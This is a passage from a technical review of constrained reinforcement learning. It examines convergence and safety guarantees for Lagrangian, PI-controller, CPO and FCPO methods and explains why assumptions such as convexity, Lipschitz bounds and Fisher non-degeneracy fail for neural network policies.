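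Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some methods designed for the tabular case have much better convergence rates. Their own method has the advantage of extending to log-linear policies, which choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Each update computes an ideal new policy and then fits the weights to it, and this fitting problem is convex in the weights.

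The rate is again 1/ε⁶, now without the convexity assumption, but only if the parametrisation gap is practically zero, meaning that the features can represent every ideal update almost perfectly. The proof in the appendix requires a fitting error of order 1/T⁸, which is ε¹⁶. (The main text prints the bound as 1/ε¹⁶, apparently by mistake.) For ε = 0.1, the allowed error is about 10⁻¹⁶, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

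No theorem covers neural networks, because neither the fitting problem nor the subproblem has a guarantee. Lu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots that had to keep a speed-related cost below 25. They used two inner solvers, PPO and a newer policy-gradient method called SPMA, and compared them with PPO-Lag (PPO with an ordinary multiplier) and CPO, which handles the constraint inside each policy update. The table gives the final policies' cost minus the limit, so positive numbers are violations. "Worst" is the worst of five training runs.

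| Method | Ant, mean | Ant, worst | HalfCheetah, mean | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, mean | Hopper, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented, SPMA | −2.7 | 7.2 | −0.7 | 1.9 | −6.1 | −2.7 |
| Augmented, PPO | 2.4 | 12.7 | −7.1 | −3.8 | −9.9 | −2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | −5.0 | −2.3 | −7.7 | −3.2 | −6.6 | 7.7 |
| CPO | −11.3 | −4.0 | 6.2 | 68.6 | 3.9 | 50.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the SPMA version satisfies the constraint most consistently. It avoids failures as large as CPO's, and its returns are within 3% of PPO-Lag's. But PPO-Lag, which has no comparable guarantee, stayed within the limit in every run on two of the three robots, while the SPMA version did so on one. Lu and colleagues also tuned the multiplier's step size separately in the experiments, whereas in the theory the penalty weight determines it.

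### Controllers for the multiplier

Many practitioners keep the ordinary Lagrangian and change only how the multiplier is updated. The plain update overshoots because it adds up all past violations, which control engineers call integral control. A PI controller adds a proportional term to the update, a multiple of the latest change in the violation. A PID controller also responds to how that change is changing.

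Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, show the effect on an image classifier that had to keep at most 30% of the connections in each layer. With the plain multiplier update, layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which reduced accuracy. With a PI controller, they ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it.

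Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien explain why this works. A gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian weights the constraint's gradient by λₜ₊₁ + κg(θₜ). If the multiplier has step size η, this weight changes from one step to the next by

ηg(θₜ) + κ(g(θₜ) − g(θₜ₋₁)),

which is the PI rule with proportional gain κ. For equality constraints the two methods produce identical parameters, and for inequalities they converge to the same solutions. PI control therefore inherits the local guarantee and its limits. The equivalence holds only when each multiplier update comes with a single gradient step on the parameters, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian otherwise.

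More elaborate controllers require their own assumptions. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate and cancel the disturbance that policy updates cause in the cost, and report up to 74% fewer violations. Their formula for a safe controller setting requires bounds on how strongly that disturbance depends on the current cost and its rate of change. This is a Lipschitz assumption about the training process itself, and its constants are unknown for a neural network.

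Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, choose the multiplier by minimising a function that they designed to be strongly convex in the multiplier, so the assumption holds by construction. The multiplier responds continuously to changes in cost and can rise before the average cost reaches the limit. Their convergence theorem covers tabular policies with an entropy term, but their evidence for neural networks is only experimental.

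None of these controllers keeps the policy within its limit during training. Sohrabi and colleagues say the same of Lagrangian methods in general, and judge a method by whether the constraints hold when training ends.

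## Large neural networks around their best parameters

The parameters of a neural network can change in many directions without changing the policy, and a penalty on the violation cannot add curvature in those directions. Neural networks also have huge numbers of equally good optima, which often form curved surfaces. Even local convexity usually fails near an optimum on one of these surfaces.

### Different weights, same policy

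A hidden unit in a network applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the sum of its weighted inputs and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights, changes θ but not the policy. A layer of 256 different units has 256! orderings, about 10⁵⁰⁷, so every optimum has that many equally good copies, whereas a strongly convex function has only one minimum.

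Plain convexity fails as well. If the objective were convex, averaging all the copies of the best network obtained by reordering its hidden units would give a network that is just as good. But all units in a layer of the averaged network have the same weights, so a single unit could replace them. Convexity would therefore imply that no network needs more than one hidden unit per layer.

The output layer has a second symmetry. When there are finitely many actions, the network computes the scores of a softmax policy, and adding the same number to every action's score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Adding the same vector to every action's last-layer weights has this effect in every state. If 256 units and a constant term feed the last layer, the return and the cost are exactly flat in 257 directions at every θ, so the cost cannot be strongly convex even locally.

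The third symmetry comes from the most common activation, the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the policy unchanged, but makes the slope of the return with respect to the outgoing weights c times as large.

In the single decision from the first section, suppose the network picks the good action with probability σ(b·max(0, a)). At a = b = 1, this probability is 73% and its slope in b is 0.2. At a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the policy is the same but the slope is 197, and lowering b by 0.01 cuts the probability to about 0.01%. More generally, setting a = c and b = 1/c gives the same policy for any c > 0, but the slope grows in proportion to c, so no global Lipschitz constant exists. The curvature grows like c², so no global smoothness constant exists either.

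Weight decay, a penalty of (m/2)‖θ‖² on the weights, removes only some of this:

- It gives every flat softmax direction a curvature of m.
- It breaks the tie between rescaled copies, because the penalty is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. The copies with huge gradients still exist, but their objective is worse.
- It has no effect on permutations, since reordering the units does not change ‖θ‖².

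### Curved valleys

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that when a model is over-parameterised, meaning it has more weights than data points to fit, the loss is generally not convex even close to any one of the permuted copies. They study supervised learning with a squared loss.

The smallest example has two weights, one data point, output ab and target 1. Its loss is

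L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The minima form a hyperbola, ab = 1. At the midpoint between two minima (a, 1/a) and (c, 1/c) on the same branch, the product of the coordinates is (a + c)²/(4ac), which is above 1 unless a = c. The loss there is therefore positive, whereas convexity would require it to be zero. The midpoint loss is 0.16 for (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and 0.0000026 for the much closer pair (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909). The Hessian has determinant (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative when ab > 1, so every neighbourhood of every minimum contains points where the loss curves downward in some direction.

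Fitting n data points exactly means solving n equations in the network's m weights. When m > n, the solutions typically form a surface of dimension m − n. The minimisers of a convex function on a ball form a convex set, and a curved surface is not convex, so the loss is not convex on any ball in which the solution surface curves.

Liu and colleagues also prove a precise version. The loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of an exact solution if the outputs respond to the weights there and the Hessian of at least one output has rank above 2n. (In the example the rank is exactly 2, so the proposition does not cover it, but the determinant settles the matter.)

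*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes over-parameterised problems as essentially never convex, even locally. Linear models are an exception, because their solutions form a flat surface and their squared loss is convex however many weights they have.

In the example, weight decay with 0 < m < 1 reduces the minima to two points, a = b = ±√(1 − m), where the curvatures are 2m and 2 − 2m. The loss is then strongly convex near each point, though for m = 0.01 the constant μ is only about 0.02.

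With one spare ReLU unit, the penalised objective is again not locally convex. Suppose two units have incoming weights a₁, a₂ and outgoing weights b₁, b₂, all positive, so that for a positive input they act like one unit with product a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. If a₁ = b₁ = r cos φ and a₂ = b₂ = r sin φ, the product is r² and the penalty is the same for every angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees. The optima therefore form an arc of a circle, which is not a convex set.

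### A large gradient instead of convexity

The example does have a useful property. Its gradient is (ab − 1) times the vector (b, a), so

‖∇L‖² = 2(a² + b²) L.

The gradient is sizeable wherever the loss is positive, except near the origin. At the origin, the gradient is zero even though the loss is ½.

Liu and colleagues call this property PL*. A non-negative loss satisfies it on a set with constant μ > 0 if

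‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ L(θ) for every θ in the set.

PL* is the PL condition restricted to a region, with a lowest loss of zero. If the loss is also β-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers it by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), and therefore by at least a fraction μ/(2β) of its current value. Liu and colleagues show that if PL* holds in a ball around the starting weights with a large enough radius, of order 1/μ, the ball contains an exact solution and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast.

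To check PL*, they use the tangent kernel. This is an n × n matrix K whose entry for data points i and j is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the weights, one of the output at point i and one of the output at point j. In the example it is the single number a² + b². By the chain rule,

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2 λ_min(K) L,

where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue. It is positive when a small change in the weights can adjust each of the n outputs independently, which requires at least n weights.

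In very wide networks, the second derivatives of the output shrink like one over the square root of the width. The kernel K therefore hardly changes within a ball of fixed radius, so if λ_min(K) is positive at initialisation, it stays positive throughout the ball. The proof requires twice-differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU, though Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold there too. It also requires the outputs to be Lipschitz and smooth in the weights, so PL* replaces convexity but not the Lipschitz assumption.

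PL* would preserve only part of the safety argument. Along the path of steepest descent, √L falls by at least √μ/2 per unit of distance, so the nearest minimum is at most 2√(L/μ) away. Applied to the Lagrangian's excess over its minimum, this gives a bound like the one from strong convexity, but only on the distance to *some* minimiser. It doesn't matter if that minimiser is a permuted or rescaled copy of the intended one, because the copies have the same policy and therefore the same cost. But it could have a different, unsafe policy, like that of the delivery robot that minimises its Lagrangian while injuring someone on every trip. PL* does not rule this out, but an entropy term can, as it did for the robot by making its best policy unique.

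### Where PL fails too

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, found that PL can fail after a single unit is added. They study a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher is a sum of k ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the student is a sum of n such units. The loss is the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over normally distributed inputs.

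When the student network has as many units as the teacher (n = k), there are k! global minima, one for each ordering of the units. The loss is strongly convex around each of them, with a curvature of at least 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09 at the minimum. If the student has any extra units, two student units can share one teacher unit in any proportion, so the minima form a continuum. Safran and colleagues prove that neither local convexity nor the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition then holds around any global minimum where the loss is differentiable.

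To see why, suppose two student units point in the same direction, and one is then tilted slightly to the left and the other equally to the right. Their errors cancel except for inputs near the boundary where the units switch on. For a tilt of size ε, a direct calculation gives a loss of order ε³ and a squared gradient of order ε⁴. The ratio of squared gradient to loss therefore goes to zero with ε, so no positive constant μ works.

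This does not contradict the result for wide networks, which concerns a finite data set with fewer points than weights. Safran and colleagues average over infinitely many inputs, so no finite network has enough weights to adjust every output independently. An expected return over a continuous range of states is closer to their setting.

Training can also succeed when PL fails. Safran and colleagues show that the loss still curves upward in most directions away from a global minimum. In earlier experiments by two of the same researchers, gradient descent often got stuck in bad local minima when n = k. With two extra units, it never got stuck in any network of up to 20 units. Extra units therefore seem to make good solutions easier to find while removing the properties that convergence proofs use.

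### From fixed data to a changing policy

In reinforcement learning there is no fixed list of correct outputs, and a new policy visits new states. For finitely many states, though, the chain rule still gives a useful result. Let g be the gradient of the objective f with respect to the table of all scores, and let K be the tangent kernel over all state-action pairs. Then

‖∇f(θ)‖² = gᵀKg ≥ λ_min(K) ‖g‖².

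If the tabular problem satisfies gradient domination with constant α, the network satisfies it with constant α√λ_min(K).

The tabular guarantee therefore carries over to wide networks, along with its weaknesses. The constant α still approaches zero as a softmax policy's probability of choosing a good action does, and it still depends on how often training visits the important states. The new factor, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, can also be tiny. It is 0.001 for two similar states whose kernel matrix has entries of 1 on the diagonal and 0.999 off it. With a continuous range of states, this eigenvalue generally has no positive lower bound.

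In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant and the scores are linear in the weights around their starting values. The policy is then log-linear, like those that Lu and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian method covers. If the score gradients at the start have length at most B, the gradient of log π is at most 2B and its curvature at most B², for all weights. These bounds justify the Lipschitz and smoothness assumptions on log π in this limit.

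Proofs for natural policy gradients also need the network to fit each action's advantage well, meaning how much better the action is than average. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity* (Jin, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) cites Wang and others (2019) for the claim that this fitting error can be close to zero when the policy class is rich.

Two things limit how much this explains. First, without an entropy term, the best softmax policy is usually deterministic in some states, which requires infinite scores, so training eventually leaves any ball of fixed radius around the starting weights. Second, networks in this regime don't learn new features. According to Safran and colleagues, earlier work showed that such a model cannot learn even a single ReLU unit unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs.

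More of the wide-network theory concerns Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the return of each action. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) cites a 2020 proof by Xu and Gu that Q-learning with a wide enough network converges to the optimal policy at a rate of 1/√T.

St-Arnaud and colleagues derive a formula for how an infinitely wide network's predictions change as training moves from one batch of data to the next. The targets for the predictions depend on the network's earlier predictions, so the researchers hold the targets fixed for a while, as practical algorithms do. Within a batch of n state-action pairs, the problem is then ordinary regression, and each component of the error decays exponentially at a rate given by an eigenvalue of the kernel. They call the loss n-smooth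 and strongly convex, with the smallest eigenvalue as the strong convexity constant.

That description is right for the predictions on a fixed batch, but it does not make the loss strongly convex in the weights, because many weights in an over-parameterised network can change without affecting any prediction on the batch. The constant also depends on the data. The smallest eigenvalue is zero if a batch contains the same pair twice, and St-Arnaud and colleagues store only unique pairs in their experiments.

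One experiment tested the formula on a grid world in which an agent must find a key and unlock a door. The training loss peaked whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. The step-size schedule was restarted with each arrival to prevent training from collapsing. The formula replaced the network, so the experiment did not measure the curvature of a real network. But it does illustrate that convergence on one batch need not last when the data change.

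### Measured curvature

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) measured the curvature of PPO's losses by computing their Hessian eigenvalues on two simulated tasks (a finger that spins an object and a two-legged walker). The curvature was large in only a few directions. The paper also measured the gradient and concluded that it lies largely within the 100 directions of highest curvature.

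Training can add flat directions beyond those that symmetry provides, because it can leave hidden units inactive. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO to choose the quality of streamed video and counted the hidden units whose output was always zero. When the available bandwidth alternated between high and low, more and more units became inactive during training, and most never recovered. If a ReLU unit is off in every state the policy visits, small changes to its weights have no effect.

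The Hessian measurements concern the loss that PPO minimises on a batch of data, not the expected return. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also points out that an update can barely change the objective while greatly changing the policy, which then generates different data. The paper therefore also tracks the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. This matters even more in a constrained problem, because a direction that is flat for the return may be steep for the cost.

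*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measures flatness by a single number, the local learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the volume of weights with regret (the shortfall from the best return) below ε shrinks as ε falls. For a strongly convex function of d weights, the volume shrinks like ε^(d/2), so the coefficient is d/2. For the hyperbola it is 1/2 instead of 1, because only one of the two directions changes the regret.

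In one experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent at first moved up and left with equal probability, later headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, the regret dropped sharply and the coefficient rose. Training therefore passed through flat regions where the policy was simple but far from optimal, and gradient domination can hold there only with a small constant. The flatness also changed during training, so a single measurement at the start or end would not describe it.

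### The bounded-weights defence

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning often defend the Lipschitz assumption in a single sentence. In *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) assume that log π is G-Lipschitz and B-smooth in the policy parameters θ, for every state, action and θ. They say many widely used policies satisfy this, "such as the class of neural networks with bounded weights". But they let θ range over all real vectors, and their algorithm has no step that keeps the weights bounded. Jin and colleagues make the same two assumptions for all real parameter vectors and call them standard.

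*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more careful assumption that the parameter set is bounded, which it justifies by "bounded iterates induced by trust-region regularization, clipping, or explicit projection". Explicit projection does keep the weights bounded, but PPO's clipping does not, because it only limits the incentive to change action probabilities in each update. A ReLU network's weights can be rescaled without changing any probability, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

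If the weights and inputs are bounded, whether the assumptions hold depends on the activation function. With a smooth activation such as tanh, log π is both Lipschitz and smooth. With ReLU, log π is still Lipschitz, but it has kinks where a unit switches on or off, so the smoothness assumption of Mondal and Aggarwal fails for individual states.

Averaging over a continuous range of states can remove the kinks. Safran and colleagues prove that their average loss is twice continuously differentiable wherever every unit has at least one nonzero weight. The expected return may therefore be smooth where log π is not, but this must be proved separately. Zhang and colleagues assume smoothness only for the expected return and cost, but they don't prove it for the ReLU networks in their experiments.

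The size of the constant matters too. Take a network with D weight matrices, none of which can stretch a vector by more than a factor s. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and the activation stretches nothing, as with ReLU and tanh. A change of size δ in one matrix passes through the other D − 1 matrices, so it changes the scores by at most δs^(D−1). Combining all D matrices and the softmax gives

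G ≤ √(2D) · s^(D−1).

| Weight matrices D | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 61 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2,290 | 8.7 million |
| 50 | 10 | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10³⁵ |

In the worst case the growth is exponential, because a chain of single ReLU units with weights s has slopes of s^(D−1). Slopes may be much smaller in typical networks. The smoothness constant grows even faster, since the softmax alone can contribute a curvature of up to G²/4 under the bound, which is 1.3 million for D = 10 and s = 2.

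Mondal and Aggarwal bound the gradient of the Lagrangian by G(1 + λ_max)/(1 − γ)², where λ_max is the largest multiplier they allow. With γ = 0.99 and a strictly safe policy whose slack is 1, λ_max is 200. The bound is then about 20 million even for the modest network with D = 3 and s = 2.

Weight decay keeps the parameters in a bounded set without projection, but the set is large. If the return lies between −100 and 100 and training never raises the penalised objective, ‖θ‖² can exceed its starting value by at most 400/m. For m = 0.0001, this allows ‖θ‖ to reach 2,000. In a network with three weight matrices, G could then be as large as 3.3 million.

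Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues bound the average size of the projected gradient steps, not the distance from the best policy. Their bound for the multiplier includes a term of the order of the largest possible constraint violation, and this term does not shrink with longer training. The theorem therefore guarantees little about safety. In their driving simulation, the collision rate fell from 0.262 with PPO to 0.143 with the stricter version of their method. This is encouraging, but each method had only three training runs, and the spread was about 0.11 for both.

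### Flat directions and the Fisher matrix

Mondal and Aggarwal's theorem has a further assumption, Fisher non-degeneracy. The Fisher matrix is

F(θ) = E[∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ],

averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits. It measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the policy. For a small step v, the average KL divergence between the old and the new policy is about ½vᵀF(θ)v. The assumption requires vᵀF(θ)v ≥ μ_F‖v‖² for some μ_F > 0, every v and every θ.

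The natural policy gradient algorithm finds its direction ω by minimising a quadratic function with Hessian F(θ). Non-degeneracy of F(θ) makes this inner problem strongly convex, which makes ω unique and bounds its length, but it does not make the return strongly concave.

If moving the parameters in a direction v leaves the policy unchanged, ∇log π has no component along v and vᵀF(θ)v = 0, so a single such flat direction violates the assumption that the Fisher matrix F(θ) is positive definite. A softmax policy with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units has at least 769 flat directions at almost every θ. Of these, 257 exist because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and 512 exist because each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias can be scaled up while its outgoing weights are scaled down to compensate. Permuting hidden units also leaves the policy unchanged,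 but it adds no flat directions because it moves θ to a separate point rather than along a continuous path.

Networks with tanh activations and continuous actions can avoid both continuous symmetries, but they also violate the assumption. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect. Since θ can be any real vector, these points are allowed, and no network with a trained hidden layer satisfies the assumption at them. Mondal and Aggarwal do cite a class of policies that meets all their assumptions, so the theorem applies to at least that class.

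The assumption also conflicts with the remark that networks with many parameters make the approximation error negligible. In a problem with |S| states and |A| actions, F has rank at most |S|(|A| − 1). If the network has more weights than that, as it does in the wide-network theory for finite problems, F is singular at every θ.

Even with one parameter and no symmetry, a policy's Fisher information F can approach zero. In the single-choice problem, F is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), which goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. When the probability of the good action is 99%, F is 0.0099. Mondal and Aggarwal's error bound contains 1/μ_F², where μ_F is a lower bound on F, so this term is then at least about 10,000.

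Their result is otherwise strong, reducing the number of samples needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², which matches the known lower bound in ε. The sample count still includes a factor of (1 − γ)⁻⁷, which is 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.99. The result also bounds the average violation over all policies in training, not the violation of the last one. Jin and colleagues also list an assumption headed "Positive definite Fisher information", but as printed it bounds the matrix from above, which follows from their Lipschitz assumption and does not rule out flat directions.

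Exact symmetries are easier to handle, because the gradients of return and cost have no component along directions that leave the policy unchanged, so an algorithm can ignore those directions. The pseudoinverse of F in Mondal and Aggarwal's idealised update does this automatically. A proof could then replace μ_F with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of F. That eigenvalue can still be arbitrarily close to zero, for example when a policy is nearly deterministic or a unit's outgoing weights are tiny. Adding a small multiple ζ of the identity matrix to F guarantees a lower bound of ζ on the eigenvalues, but it biases the update. With ζ = 0.01, the factor 1/μ_F² is again 10,000.

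## Training that must stay safe at every update

The guarantees so far concern the last policy in training or an average over all policies. That is enough in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. But if a robot learns on a factory floor, every intermediate policy controls a real machine, so each update must keep the policy safe. This requires a bound on how much the expected cost can increase in one update. Several methods provide one without assuming convexity, but each bound contains a constant, and the guarantee holds only if someone knows that constant or an overestimate of it.

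### The performance difference lemma

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive a limit of this kind. Let π be the current policy and π′ the next one. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The performance difference lemma, which they take from Kakade and Langford (2002), states that

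C(π′) − C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[A(s, a)],

where the average E is over the states that π′ visits and the actions that π′ takes there. To see why, let π′ choose the first t actions and π all later ones. Raising t by one changes only who picks a single action, and this adds γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ) to the cost on average. At t = 0 the cost is C(π), and as t grows it approaches C(π′), so the sum of all these changes is the difference between the two.

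The lemma is exact, but it depends on how often π′ visits each state, which nobody knows before running π′. Achiam and colleagues therefore use π's visit frequencies instead. For the delivery robot, the predicted change in the probability of harm is then q(p′ − p) + p(q′ − q), and the error is (p′ − p)(q′ − q). If p and q both rise from 0.4 to 0.51, the predicted probability of harm is 0.248, just within the limit of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.260.

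Three steps bound the error in general.

1. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average of A(s, a) under π′. Swapping the state frequencies changes the overall average by at most ε times the total difference between the two sets of frequencies.
2. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states that π visits. A different action can lead to different states for the rest of the episode, so the state frequencies differ by at most 2γD/(1−γ) in total.
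3. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at most √(δ/2) if the average KL divergence between the policies is at most δ.

An update that keeps the predicted cost within the limit d and the average KL divergence within δ therefore satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1−γ)².

The argument amounts to a global Lipschitz condition on the cost with respect to the action probabilities rather than the weights, so it holds for networks of any size with unbounded weights. It does not use convexity or a gradient.

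### What the implementation solves

The safest way to use the bound is to add the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit, which would make every updated policy safe. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the error term is 14,000 times the square root of the KL divergence. A policy whose cost is 10 units below the limit could then move by a KL divergence of only 5 × 10⁻⁷, even if the predicted cost stayed the same.

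Achiam and colleagues therefore leave out the error term and limit the KL divergence between the new and current policies to a larger δ, such as 0.01. The policies within this limit form the trust region. The resulting method is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

Even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a network, so the implementation approximates it. Let x be the change in the weights, u the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, c the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit (negative if there is slack), and F the Fisher matrix. CPO then solves

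maximise uᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀFx ≤ δ.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) approximates the return and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic, so the problem it solves at each update is convex even if the true return and cost are not. The solution is x = (1/λ)F⁻¹(u − νb), where F is the Fisher information matrix, u and b are the gradients of the return and cost, and λ and ν are the multipliers for the trust region and cost limit. With a single cost constraint, both multipliers have closed-form solutions. CPO computes ν from scratch at every update, whereas primal-dual methods adjust it gradually and can react too slowly when the policy has just learned dangerous behaviour.

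Achiam and colleagues also assume that F is positive definite, but for most networks it isn't, because of the flat directions described in the previous section. Their program uses an iterative method to approximate the products it needs without inverting F.

Three further devices deal with approximation errors:

- A line search shortens the step until estimates from sampled episodes satisfy both limits.
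- If no step within the trust region can bring an unsafe policy back under the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost.
- Most of the experiments add a safety margin to the cost, in the form of a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps.

### A worst case of 1,400

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound allows a violation of

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400.

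If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100. The bound therefore allows 14 times the cost of the worst possible policy, so it excludes no policy. Choosing ε = 1 isn't especially pessimistic, because shifting 1% of the probability in some state to an action with a cost advantage of 100 is enough to reach it. The bound would fall to 1 only if δ were about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

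In the published experiments γ was 0.995, which raises the bound to about 5,600, while the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. In the smallest task, a simulated point mass had 15 steps per episode to collect apples and avoid bombs. The map held eight bombs at a cost of 1 each, so no policy could incur a cost above 8.

The actual violations were far smaller than the bound. Achiam and colleagues report that CPO approximately enforced the limit in all their tasks, including those with a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and that in the two simplest the cost followed the limit almost exactly. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected. In most tasks these results are for the cost with the added margin, but a separate test showed that CPO nearly satisfied the true limit even without the margin.

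Lu and colleagues saw larger violations in their robot experiments, where the worst CPO run exceeded a limit of 25 by 68.6. Almost any result would be compatible with the theorem, including this one, so the theorem explains little of CPO's fairly good record. That record seems to come from small steps, line searches and margins.

### An exact penalty inside the trust region

CPO needs its recovery step because the trust region may contain no safe policy when the current policy is far over the cost limit. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the limit with a penalty. Its method, FCPO, maximises the predicted return minus σ times the predicted violation, within a trust region. Every policy in that region is admissible, so each update has a solution wherever training starts. The penalty is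 exact, meaning that it does not change the solution if σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier.

They prove that an idealised version never increases the violation and keeps safe policies safe. Like the safest form of CPO, that version includes the full error term and would take tiny steps, so they drop the term, as CPO does in practice. The resulting bound is the CPO bound plus any predicted violation that the update leaves in place, so it is no tighter. The practical version trains a network with PPO's clipped objective and stops an update early if the KL divergence gets too large.

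The table gives the average cost of trained policies in eight simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. FOCOPS is an earlier variant of CPO that avoids computations with the Fisher matrix.

| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 15.0 | 84.1 | 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 64.7 | 92.1 | 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 26.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 30.3 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 14.3 | 13.9 | 17.1 |
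| HalfCheetah | 21.0 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 26.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 0.2 | 20.4 | 5.9 |

FCPO met the limit in six tasks, CPO in four and FOCOPS in three. FCPO also earned the highest reward in every task. CPO's result for CarCircle is identical to another method's, including the standard deviations, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

But these averages come from evaluating one trained policy per task with ten random seeds, and FCPO's costs in CarCircle had a standard deviation of 31. Costs that all stayed between 0 and the limit of 25 couldn't vary that much, so some evaluations must have exceeded the limit. The evaluation also removed the policies' random noise, so it is only weak evidence of how safe the noisy policies were during training.

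### Step sizes from a smoothness constant

A trust region limits how far the policy moves. Another approach uses the smoothness constant β to limit how far the weights move. If β is known, gradient ascent with step size 1/β never lowers the return, whether or not the return is concave. Training that starts from a safe policy therefore stays safe if harm shows up as low reward, so that every policy above a certain return counts as safe.

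One can compute β for smoothing policies. A class of policies is smoothing if the averages of ‖∇log π‖, its square, and the size of the second derivative of log π over the policy's actions stay below fixed constants ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃, respectively, in every state and for all parameters. This is weaker than the assumption of Mondal and Aggarwal, who bound ∇log π for every action. A policy that draws actions from a normal distribution violates their assumption because ∇log π grows with the distance between the action and the mean, but the averages are still finite.

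For rewards between −1 and 1, smoothing policies have

β ≤ (ξ₂ + ξ₃)/(1−γ)².

The reason is that the probability of reaching a given reward at step t depends on t + 1 action choices. The gradients of log π for these choices have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the squared length of their sum is at most (t + 1)ξ₂ on average. The second derivatives contribute at most (t + 1)ξ₃. Weighting by γᵗ and adding up over all steps gives the factor 1/(1−γ)². (An older version of the bound also used ξ₁ and had a third factor of 1/(1−γ).)

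Two common policy classes qualify if their feature vectors have length at most 1. A Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ and a mean linear in the features has ξ₂ = ξ₃ = 1/σ². A softmax policy with scores linear in the features has ξ₂ and ξ₃ of at most 1. A neural network qualifies if its outputs have bounded first and second derivatives with respect to the weights, which for most networks requires bounded weights.

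With γ = 0.99, the softmax bound is 20,000, far below the 8 million from the general formula in the tabular case. For a normal distribution with σ = 0.5, the bound is 80,000.

In practice the gradient has to come from sampled episodes. Suppose an estimate from N episodes is within e/√N of the true gradient with high probability, and has length G. The guaranteed improvement from a step of size η is then

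ηG(G − e/√N) − η²βG²/2,

as long as G exceeds e/√N. The improvement per episode is greatest with N = 4e²/G² and η = 1/(2β), when each update gains at least G²/(8β).

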